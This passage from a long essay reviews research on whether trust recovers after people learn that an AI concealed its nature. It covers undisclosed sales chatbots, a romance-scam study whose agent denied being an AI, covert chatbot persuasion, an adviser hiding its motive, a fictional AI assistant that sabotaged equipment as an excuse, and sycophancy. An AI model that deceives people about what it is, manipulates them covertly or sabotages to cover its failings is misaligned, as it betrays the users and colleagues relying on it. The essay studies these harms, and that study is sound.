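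The other group missing at Berkeley, players who knew from the start that they were playing with a computer, matters more for repair. The undeceived players had human partners, so the comparison is closer to H − L, the total drop in trust, than to U − L, the part due to concealment. Some of the women may have stayed away because an hour with a computer seemed pointless in retrospect, and they might have felt the same if the researchers had told them about the computer at the beginning.

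Epley and Huff (1998), in *Suspicion, affective response, and educational benefit as a result of deception in psychology research*, compared deceived people who were told about the deception with deceived people who were not. Those who were told were more suspicious, and remained so three months later. They reported little other harm.

This is the most direct evidence that disclosure itself makes people suspicious, since both groups had been deceived in the same way. It is also better evidence than Berkeley's on how long the effect lasts, because three months is long enough for most people to forget the details of an hour in a laboratory. However, it supports the optimists' view of resentment.

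However, Epley and Huff measured people's self-reported suspicion, and several later studies have found little evidence that it affects behaviour.

### Larger studies, smaller effects

Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, tested direct exposure to deception in one experiment and indirect exposure in another. Neither significantly affected the validity of their results. The direct-exposure experiment repeated the Berkeley design but lost only 8 per cent of its participants between the two stages, compared with 45 per cent at Berkeley. With nearly all participants returning, those who had been deceived behaved like those who had not.

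This makes it more likely that the odd gambling at Berkeley came from chance or from who chose to return. It is weaker evidence about the women who stayed away, because a study that brings almost everyone back can't show who would have preferred not to come. For a company, losing those customers may be the main harm.

Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch's study of more than 600 people, described earlier, also found no sign that past deception had made people suspicious. According to the Psychonomic Society, this was true whether participants raised suspicions unprompted or admitted them when the researchers asked. The games included the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

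If distrust spreads by reputation, their comparison of participant pools should show more wariness where deception is allowed than in the economists' protected pools, even among people who had not yet been deceived. Unprompted suspicion was no more common in the pools that allow deception. When asked outright, psychology participants expressed more suspicion than economics participants, but online participants expressed the least, although researchers can usually deceive them too. This pattern shows little sign of Kelman's spoiled common good, though the pools probably differ in many other ways.

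The coin-flip and die-roll experiments described earlier are the largest of these studies. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser recruited 927 online workers for the first study and 1,209 for the second. In the first, people flipped a coin ten times and earned five cents for each win they reported. In the second, they rolled a die and reported the result for up to 50 cents. Nobody could check their answers. The researchers told some participants the study's true purpose, others only part of it, and others a false one. In the second study, they told a further group that the research was about "Juggling Clowns", to make them suspect a trick.

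If everyone had reported honestly, people would have earned half the maximum on average. They claimed 58 per cent of the maximum in the coin study and 69 per cent in the die study, so some cheated, but the stated purpose made no reliable difference. The clown story raised suspicion, but people who were told it cheated no more than those in the other groups.

This experiment's random assignment tested the effect of giving participants a false purpose, not of disclosing it, because they flipped the coin or rolled the die before anyone told them about the deception. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. The evidence about disclosure comes from asking participants whether they remembered earlier deceptions. Those who did were more suspicious, which conflicts with what Krasnow and colleagues found. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to identify the purpose the researchers had given them,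 and they spent about 13 seconds on the debriefing page, compared with 8 seconds for those who remembered none, so perhaps they had learned to read study materials more carefully.

### Trust in scientists

Hoes and Altay, in *Debriefing Dilemmas*, a conference paper from the University of Zurich, raise Kelman's worry about the debriefing itself. They suggest that revealing a deception may lower participants' trust in scientists and make them less willing to take part again. They planned to compare a standard debriefing, an enhanced debriefing and no debriefing, and to track trust and how many participants returned for later rounds.

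*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports an experiment in which 896 people in the United States received no debriefing, a standard one, or a specific one with fact-checks and links to sources. Both debriefings made people see the study as more transparent and feel less manipulated. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in false news. Naming the stolen camera had a similar effect in Greenspan and Loftus's experiment. The standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in true news.

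So people thought better of the researchers who had admitted the deception, but after the standard debriefing they also thought slightly worse of accurate news stories. The two views together predict this. The spillover appeared with the general warning but not with the specific one. A company that admits "some of what our agent told you may have been inaccurate" might therefore do more harm to trust in other companies' honest statements than one that says exactly what was false.

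Hoes and Altay were concerned about trust in scientists generally, which approval of one study does not establish. In Rahwan and colleagues' second study, most people expected that deception would not change their trust in researchers. But among the 132 who remembered no earlier deception, 31 per cent expected to lose some trust.

### Suspicion that people act on

Much of the apparent conflict arises because some studies measured stated suspicion and others measured behaviour. Epley and Huff asked participants about their suspicion and found that it lasted, while the studies that found no lasting effect mostly measured how people played. A person can remain suspicious without playing differently. Rahwan and colleagues saw this difference within a single sample, in which participants expected suspicion to be the main after-effect of deception, but only a minority had changed their behaviour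 or expected to.

Stated suspicion is also a poor measure. According to *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, several studies have found that participants who say they were suspicious behaved as if they had been fooled. They may be exaggerating, perhaps because being asked makes them think there was something to suspect, though the paper's own results do not support this explanation. However, *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that participants are often unwilling to admit that they suspected a deception or knew about the study beforehand. Offering a reward and asking by computer helped only modestly.

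Behaviour can also fail to reveal suspicion, because many of these tasks give a suspicious person no reason to act differently. Someone who thinks the other player in a dictator game may not exist might still give some money in case the person is real.

A distrustful person loses almost nothing by staying away from later experiments, which may be why the strongest Berkeley result concerned who came back. In a survey of mostly American students that Rahwan and colleagues cite, a quarter said they would be less willing to take part in future experiments if they knew researchers had deceived them.

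A recent field experiment with a chatbot shows a similar gap between trust and willingness to return. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared users whom a chatbot covertly tried to persuade with users it left alone. The first group was slightly more likely to feel that the platform was biased and was trying to persuade them. The two groups reported about the same trust in the platform and used it about as much during the study, but the first group was less willing to use it in future, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The drop is small, but a company that asked only about trust would have missed it. These users had noticed the persuasion for themselves, as nobody had disclosed it to them.

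### Mild and personal deceptions

The deceptions in these studies also differed greatly in severity. Misleading participants about a study's purpose is among the mildest. In the second of Rahwan and colleagues' studies, 78 per cent of participants said that researchers should be allowed to do this. They were more concerned about receiving false feedback about themselves and about researchers secretly filming them or tracking their eyes. Hertwig and Ortmann likewise suspect that the evidence on resentment is so mixed because the deceptions differed in kind and severity.

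Participants may also have been more willing to accept deception themselves than they expected others to be. When Rahwan and colleagues paid them to guess what their peers thought, they guessed on average that only 54 per cent would accept being given a false purpose for a study. Those who remembered no earlier deception guessed 44 per cent. Participants who remembered being deceived were more relaxed about it, which could mean that deception is less upsetting than it sounds, or that the people it upset had stopped taking part in studies.

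Concealing an AI can fall almost anywhere on this scale. The Berkeley players could not talk to their partner, so learning that it was a computer can't have embarrassed them much. Someone who has described their marriage to an AI they thought was a human volunteer has more at stake, and the lack of lasting distrust among people who rolled dice is weak evidence of how that person would react.

However, the severity of a deception may explain less than it seems to. Boynton and colleagues found that false feedback did not damage trust in psychological researchers, although it is one of the deceptions that people say concern them most. The deceptions people call worrying may not be the ones that make them less trusting. Researchers could test this for AI by randomly assigning people to discuss either a lost parcel or a personal problem with the same undeclared AI, then telling everyone the truth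 and inviting them back a month later.

### The next conversation

How similar the next situation is to the first might explain more. In Brock and Becker's experiment, full debriefing made people resistant only when the second study visibly resembled the first, and Rahwan and colleagues' participants more often reported changing their behaviour in similar tasks than in different ones. If so, people learn something narrow from a disclosure, such as "the other player may be a computer", and apply it only where it seems relevant.

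The Berkeley results don't fit this account well. The second experiment again paired people with an anonymous partner on a computer at the same laboratory, and deceived players still gave and cooperated about as much as the others. But three weeks had passed, and the researcher and games were new. Anna's customer could be talking to Mark ten minutes later in an identical chat window, and Mark could easily be an AI too. None of the experiments described here had a second encounter so close to the first in both time and form, so all of them may understate how much distrust would carry over.

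The Berkeley laboratory does not assume that the effect wears off. It keeps separate participant lists for studies without deception and studies that may deceive, and moves people from the first list to the second once researchers have deceived them.

### Which others people come to distrust

When one AI misbehaves, people may think worse of AIs in general. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 720 people to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Readers of the first version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, about equally for chatbots and humans.

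A second study, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They cite a similar result by Longoni and colleagues, whose participants generalized more from an AI's mistake in a welfare programme to other AIs than from a human official's mistake to other officials.

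These were reactions to short stories about sabotage, and Ezal never pretended to be a person. But the reactions suggest that an admission from Anna's company could hurt companies whose AIs have always identified themselves. General trust in AI fell in both groups in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which is consistent with this, although everyone in that study also knew they were dealing with an AI.

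A customer who has been through the Anna episode can be wary of AIs and still trust people if every AI is labeled. When some AIs are unlabeled, the customer doubts people too, so an AI that passes for human could damage people's reputation in a way that the human Ezal did not.

Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help with writing replies on a mental health forum, expected distrust to spread there if such tools became common. One said that people would be left asking, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The researchers call this an "authorship spillover effect", in which readers doubt even the replies that people write themselves, but they did not measure it. If the participants are right, better AI replies would not help, because readers would doubt a volunteer's own thoughtful answer as much as a bot's.

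## Whether people object to the machine or to the deception

Someone who leaves a mental health forum because any reply might come from a bot could have either of two complaints. They may want comfort only from people, in which case labels would help them skip the AI replies but would not make those replies more welcome. Or they may be content to read an AI's reply as long as they are told what it is.

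Anna's customer, too, could dislike dealing with an AI or dislike having been fooled. The first complaint appears in the AI penalty, H − U, and the second in the deception penalty, U − L. An apology might reduce the deception penalty, but it won't repair the AI penalty.

Few experiments can separate the penalty for being an AI from the penalty for concealing it. Most of those below have no group that found out late that it was dealing with an AI, so they measure only the AI penalty. The Berkeley trust game had no group that knew from the start, so it measured both penalties combined.

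Researchers could also reverse the lie by telling people that a human partner is an AI. People who later learn the truth have been deceived but have no machine to object to. Two of the experiments below used this lie, but neither reports how people felt when they learned the truth.

### An insurer that denied using AI

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) came closest to having all three groups. Its 401 American participants imagined dealing with a fictitious health insurer and finding that it covered less than they had hoped. They read whether the insurer said it used AI and, on the next screen, whether it did. They then rated how cheated, betrayed and lied to they felt on a seven-point scale.

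The average betrayal score was 4.37 when the insurer truthfully said it did not use AI, 5.06 when it used AI openly, and 5.51 when it used AI and denied it. Using AI openly therefore added 0.69 points, and lying about it added another 0.45. On these figures, using AI accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase. With only about 100 people in each group, the true split could easily be closer to even.

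The study's health insurance setting may also exaggerate the AI penalty. Many Americans have heard of insurers using algorithms to deny claims, and everyone in the study had just read about disappointing insurance coverage. People might object less to an AI in another setting, such as parcel tracking.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasize the comparison between the insurer that denied using AI and the one that was honest about not using it. The difference includes the penalty for using AI as well as the penalty for lying, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the lie.

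They also tested the reverse lie, with an insurer that claimed to use AI and did not. People judged it no more harshly than an insurer that used AI openly, but the lying insurer had also kept AI out of its decisions. If the two effects simply add up, the lie would raise betrayal by 0.45 and the absence of AI would lower it by 0.69, leaving a difference of 0.24 that a study of this size could easily miss. So people may have minded this lie about as much as the lie that hid the use of AI.

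### Playing against a known bot

People react to the word "bot" even when they can't talk to their partner. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half played with a person and half with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

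The bot's partners cooperated 46 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the partners of humans. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they were told it was a bot, which erased its advantage. The gap was still there after 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a human made no difference. "People just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*.

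Prejudice may not be the whole explanation. Defecting against a bot hurts nobody, so some players may have trusted it but seen no reason to be kind. When players defected, the bot also lowered its expectations of them and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation, so part of the later gap may come from the bot's own play. But the label already made a difference in the second and third rounds, regardless of what the partner had done before.

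### Getting close to a partner

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied a more personal kind of exchange. They used a procedure that makes strangers feel close by having them take turns answering questions about themselves. In their first study, 322 students at German universities believed they were doing this live with another student, but the partner's answers had been written in advance, half the time by people and half by PaLM 2, a Google language model playing invented students.

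Afterwards the students showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. After personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the AI than to the humans (4.48 versus 3.85). The AI's answers contained more about feelings and relationships, and the students opened up more in return. After small talk the humans scored higher, but not significantly.

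For the second study, the researchers added 170 students who believed that their partner was an AI and compared them with the students from the first study who had answered the personal questions. Closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In each group, half the students were really reading a person's answers and the other half an AI's. The averages imply that the AI label reduced closeness more when an AI had written the answers, by roughly 0.7 points, although the label's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer.

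Students who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, which may partly explain why they felt less close. Their closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the exchange, nearly as much as the 1.2 points among students who thought they had a human partner.

The study's findings are about closeness, which is different from trust. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a trust game, but nearly half the students sent the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse. They told the students the truth by email two weeks after the study ended, nearly four months after the first of them could have taken part. If they had used that email to ask the students again how close they felt, they could have measured the deception penalty by comparing the answers with those of students who had known about the AI from the start.

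### Arguing about conspiracies

In some settings, an AI seems to be just as persuasive when it is labelled as an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some people thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Whom people thought they were talking to made no significant difference.

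"Expert" is a vaguer label than "human". In later comments, 45 per cent of the people in that group clearly described a human and 21 per cent suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. But leaving out the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, which is plausible because a person can weigh a fact without knowing who supplied it. In an interview with Dolan (2025) for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautioned that the source could still matter in other settings.

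The AI label did matter in a similar experiment the next year. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 argue with them about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. The researchers expected the label to help because people wouldn't fear losing face in front of a machine. Instead, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were arguing with an AI, and by about 13 among people who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People found the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

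Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may explain some of this gap. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and the researchers could not remove similar sceptics from the group that knew about the AI. If so, the human label would look more persuasive than it was.

Both experiments measured persuasion, but someone may accept a well-supported argument from a partner they don't trust. Neither team measured whether people's beliefs changed after they learned that the supposed human they had argued with was an AI.

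### Companies that keep quiet about their chatbots

The best evidence that concealment reduces trust comes from four experiments in 2023 on companies that hide their use of chatbots. In one, 155 people read about a company whose phone chatbot sounded exactly like a person. Some read that the company would tell callers about the chatbot, some that it would not, and the rest were not told whether it would. Everyone knew that the company used AI, so a general dislike of AI cannot explain any difference between the groups.

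People rated the secretive company as less ethical and less trustworthy than the open one. They also rated it as less ethical than the company they had read nothing about, but not significantly less trustworthy. Perhaps openness raises trust more than secrecy lowers it, or perhaps people who read nothing assumed that a company with such a lifelike chatbot would keep quiet about it. Under either explanation, the open company is rated higher, and it is the benchmark in the three-group comparison.

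These people had only read about the deception and had not themselves confided in a machine by mistake. The researchers suspected that real victims would react more strongly. That is reasonable, but victims might instead react less strongly. In Rahwan and colleagues' coin-flip and die-roll research, the people who remembered being deceived were more relaxed about deception than the others.

The other three experiments looked at employees. People who imagined working for a company that told them to hide its chatbot from customers trusted the company less, and were more inclined to leave, than people whose imagined employer was open about the chatbot or gave no instruction. In another experiment, professional recruiters assessed a job candidate whose last employer had used chatbots either openly or secretly. They offered about a sixth less pay when the employer had been secretive. Both employers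 had used AI, so the recruiters were penalizing the candidate for the concealment, which the candidate may have had no say in.

An AI can also lose trust by hiding something other than the fact that it is an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the AI adviser hid its motive. Participants' belief that AI assistants have users' interests at heart fell more if the interface warned them during the conversation than if they learned of the motive only at the debriefing. Earlier disclosure may therefore leave people with a lower opinion of AI in general, though the warned group had also seen the manipulation in more detail.

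### A week with a supposed friend

The deception lasted much longer in a simulated romance scam. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent that made typing errors, delayed its replies and had instructions to deny being an AI. The other was a trained staff member. The conversations stayed platonic.

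At the end of the week, before they knew the truth, the volunteers trusted the AI significantly more than the human. The gap was clearest in emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. The group was small, so these percentages represent only ten people and four people.

Some volunteers had briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all decided that it was a person. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. The question was also much easier by then, because volunteers knew that exactly one partner was an AI and only had to choose the more attentive and knowledgeable of the two. So the result does not mean that 20 people had guessed during the week.

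One volunteer asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its denial. After the reveal, the volunteer said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That complaint could be about the machine or about the lie. A volunteer who had known from the start might never have felt this close to the AI, but would not have had to learn later that a friend wasn't real.

The researchers did not measure trust again after the reveal, and no group knew about the AI all along, so the study cannot measure either penalty. The volunteers had also agreed in advance that the researchers might withhold some information, which may have made the reveal less of a shock.

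### Sales, advice and intimacy

None of these experiments had people talk to an AI and then measured all three groups.

| | Believed it was a person | Knew from the start | Found out late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley trust game | Yes, with a real person | No | Yes |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boissin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
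| Ballot and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Companies with hidden chatbots | No | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing |
| Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing |

The AI penalty has firmer evidence than the deception penalty, because it appears when people actually interact with a partner. It is usually modest, at about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in the closeness and COVID-19 experiments. The deception penalty has appeared almost entirely in reactions to written scenarios, and its size probably depends a good deal on what the person was using the AI for.

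In sales and customer service, the AI penalty probably accounts for more of the lost trust than the deception does. The insurer study suggests this, and customers in a telephone sales experiment bought far less from a bot that identified itself at the start. Many customers also care little about who answers them. Virginia Dignum, who studies the ethics of AI, told Scientific American that people should be able to find out afterwards that they had dealt with a bot, but added that with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer." Such a customer loses little by learning about the bot late, provided the answer was right.

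With advice, the effect of the deception depends largely on whether people can judge the reasons without trusting the adviser. If Anna explains a tariff and the customer can check the figures, it should matter little whether she is a person or an AI. Boissin and colleagues' result is consistent with this. The deception penalty should be much larger if the customer relied on Anna's story about her own phone bill, though the experiments on conspiracy beliefs did not test this.

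The deception penalty seems most likely to dominate in intimate relationships. An AI label reduced the German students' sense of closeness surprisingly little, so a general dislike of AI would not explain a very strong reaction to learning the truth late. However, the volunteer who lost a friend is only one person, and an exchange of written answers is very different from a friendship.

People also differ in how much they mind an AI in this role. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Only those who had preferred an AI rated its support above a human's. When an AI conceals what it is, people can't act on this preference, so some people who would rather talk to a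 human get an AI. Um's argument suggests that these people would also mind the deception most.

### Whether people are getting used to AI

If the AI penalty comes from unfamiliarity, it should be shrinking as more people use AI. Some recent work suggests that it is. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. In another study, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

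Labels also seem to matter less to people who know AI well. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites earlier work in which notices that a text was AI-generated often had no effect on experienced users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner identifying a chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference, probably because users already knew that. A banner warning that the chatbot tended to flatter its users slightly lowered their trust in its morals (by 0.18 standard deviations) and made them less likely to return. Users who already knew they were talking to an AI seemed to care more about its behavior than about the fact that it was an AI.

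Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear AI penalty in 2026 among people who had all used chatbots before. They suggest that disappointing experiences, bad press and worries about manipulation may have made people more cautious since Boissin and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments differed in topic, AI model and which participants they excluded, so they can't establish a trend.

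Expertise does not remove the penalty either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people who had a background in machine learning and had used language models to judge summaries of research papers. The participants could not reliably tell which summaries an AI had written, but their guesses still affected their ratings, and they tended to prefer summaries they thought a person had written. Akpinar and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI. The loss of trust was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

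These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can get used to AI they choose without getting used to AI that others use on them. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has chosen it and can stop at any time. The same person may be wary of an AI that someone else is using to persuade them, and more experience of AI may give them better reasons to be. If so, the AI penalty could fall for companions and assistants people choose but remain for an agent like Anna, which works for the company.

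To find out whether the AI penalty is falling while the deception penalty is not, researchers would need to repeat the same conversation with the same labels over several years, and include people who learn the truth late. If that is happening, a company would gain less by hiding its AI and still lose as much extra trust when customers found out. Its usual excuse, that customers would have hung up if they had known, would also become less convincing.

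## Late, partial and forced disclosure compared

The excuse that customers would have hung up is partly true. When a chatbot that sold loans by phone identified itself at the start of the call, more than half of the customers hung up. The three views still differ on whether it matters when people learn the truth, who tells them and how much they hear.

### A loan offered by phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a person. Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that an internet-based finance company in Asia called reliable borrowers who had nearly paid off a 12-month loan and offered them a renewal with a 24-hour promotion. Leeuwis also reports that the company had trained the chatbot on recordings from its call centre, and that 97 per cent of customers did not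 notice they were talking to a machine.

The human callers came from the top or bottom fifth of the company's sales staff. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the chatbot identified itself at the start of the conversation, after it, after the purchase, or never.

A chatbot that never identified itself sold as well as the best staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Hang-ups explain only part of this drop, because customers who stayed on the line also bought little. They were curt, and compared with customers who didn't know they were talking to a bot, they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before.

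Late disclosure avoided much of the loss in sales. Leeuwis reports that a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI only after customers had decided sold almost as well as the best staff. Disclosure at the end of the call led to fewer sales, perhaps because some customers could still say no. Leeuwis advises companies to wait until after the decision.

This is good evidence about sales but almost no evidence about repaired trust. The customers had already bought the loan when they learned the truth, so their purchases could not reflect their reaction to it. In the three-group comparison, these purchases reflect H, the trust people have while they still believe the caller is human, and not L, their trust after learning the truth. Cancellations, complaints and the next year's renewals would be better evidence about L.

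The sales figures also show how many purchases depended on the concealment. If 25 customers in 100 buy from an undisclosed chatbot and 5 in 100 buy from one that identifies itself first, roughly the drop Luo and colleagues found, then at least 20 of the 25 buyers would have refused if they had known. Those 20 have the most reason to object when they find out, and a company that discloses after the sale has already taken their orders.

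Disclosure at the start does not always reduce cooperation this much. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech made them more likely to respond, and still improved results when the chatbot also identified itself. A driver looking for work may care less about who is calling than a borrower who has just received an unexpected sales pitch. The outcomes also differ, since responding to a call is a much smaller commitment than taking out a loan.

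### Told in the middle of an order

Telling people during a conversation that they are talking to an AI may do more harm than telling them beforehand. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, had people order food from a fictitious delivery service through a working chatbot. In their third experiment, 214 people either saw a page beforehand saying they would be using a chatbot, learned this during the chat, or were not told.

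People who saw the page trusted the company about as much as people who heard nothing, with averages of 5.25 and 5.26 on a seven-point scale. Those who found out during the chat averaged 3.82. Deception therefore appears to have lowered trust by 1.43 points, while the use of AI appears not to have lowered it.

However, the chatbot never claimed to be human. Customers ordered by tapping buttons and pictures of pizzas, so many who weren't told it was a chatbot may have guessed. The disclosure during the chat was also clumsier and more insistent than one line on an opening page, since the bot called itself "a programmed textbot" and thanked people for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". The drop may therefore come from the interruption and not from feeling fooled.

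The drop appeared only among people who scored high on what De Cicco and colleagues call speciesism, the belief that artificial agents are inferior to humans. Some of their questions measure only whether a person prefers dealing with humans, so the result may mean little more than that people who dislike chatbots also dislike being reminded that they are talking to one. In another of the experiments, with 231 people, disclosure during the chat lowered trust from 5.35 to 4.23 when the bot was impersonal but made no significant difference when it was warm and sociable.

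Disclosure at the start ruined sales in the loan experiment but left trust intact in the pizza experiment. These results may not conflict, because the researchers had told the pizza participants to use the service, while the borrowers had to decide whether to keep listening to a stranger. A customer can also trust a company and still not want to discuss a loan with its bot. Neither experiment measured trust after a convincing impersonation had ended, so they don't show whether an operator should disclose an hour or a week afterwards.

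### Telling and being caught

Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments compared admitting the use of AI with being caught, and involved more than 5,000 people, including students, investors and hiring managers. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, did not prevent the drop.

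In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned."

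The experiments concern people who used AI, not AIs that posed as people. A customer who learns that Anna is an AI also learns that the person they thought they were writing to doesn't exist, while students whose professor used AI for grading still have a real professor. The students might be more forgiving for that reason, or less forgiving because they expected the professor's own judgement and may have paid for it.

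These comparisons also do not cover someone who first hides AI use and then volunteers the truth. They find more trust after open disclosure than after exposure, and a late confession could fall anywhere between the two. It should do better than exposure if people take it as a sign of honesty. A customer who hears about Anna from a newspaper learns that the company concealed that Anna was an AI and might never have admitted it.

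In practice, confession is hard to distinguish from exposure. Truell wrote about Cursor's support bot only after customers had complained, and a company might confess the day before it expects an article. Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, told job applicants that it was an AI if they asked. An applicant who had to ask would have less reason to consider Luna open than one who was told unprompted, but more reason than one who got a denial.

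Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested a related question with 120 people and a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Some participants later received a correction from Drew, while others received it from a web page or an "expert" chatbot. All three corrections changed beliefs about equally, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when the expert chatbot did.

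Participants knew that Drew was a chatbot, and its false claim looked like an honest mistake. One participant said that Drew's willingness to check its own statements made it seem more honest. Concealing an AI is harder to excuse as a mistake, especially when the company has chosen a human name and perhaps a photograph for it. Sen and Lee also did not test a version of Drew that made no errors, so their results show that self-correction works better than correction by someone else, but not that it leaves trust as high as if there had been no error.

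### Why a lie outlasts an unfair act

Psychologists distinguish failures of ability from failures of honesty, and people respond differently to apologies for each. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, in which participants watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Participants trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but more after a denial when it was of dishonesty.

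An apology for incompetence suggests that the person will take more care, but an apology for dishonesty confirms that the person is willing to lie. Late disclosure has the same problem, because an operator that admits it misled people also confirms that it is willing to mislead them. Denial doesn't solve this, since it works only while people might believe it.

Schweitzer and colleagues separated the effect of a lie from that of the unfair act that came with it. Their 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game like the one at Berkeley. In each round, they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who then had $18 to divide. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. After each round, participants learned what the partner had returned or, if they had kept the $6, what the partner would have returned.

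Half of the participants also received false promises. Before the first round, the partner promised to return $12, and before the second, to "really" do so this time. Before the third round, the partner sent some participants an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

Without any lies, fair behaviour was enough to restore trust. With lies, it wasn't. By the researchers' estimate, deceived participants who got no further message would go on passing 37 percentage points less often in the long run than undeceived ones, although both had watched the same partner return the same amounts. After the last round, participants rated how far they trusted their partner:

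| Message before the third round | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Apology | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology and promise | 4.85 | 2.64 |

The lies did their damage partly by making later promises less effective. A promise made undeceived participants 58 percentage points more likely to pass in the third round, but deceived ones only about 7 points more likely. An apology made no significant difference to either group. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a lie also makes an unfair act look intentional, whereas a partner who keeps the money without first promising to share it may be careless or confused about the rules.

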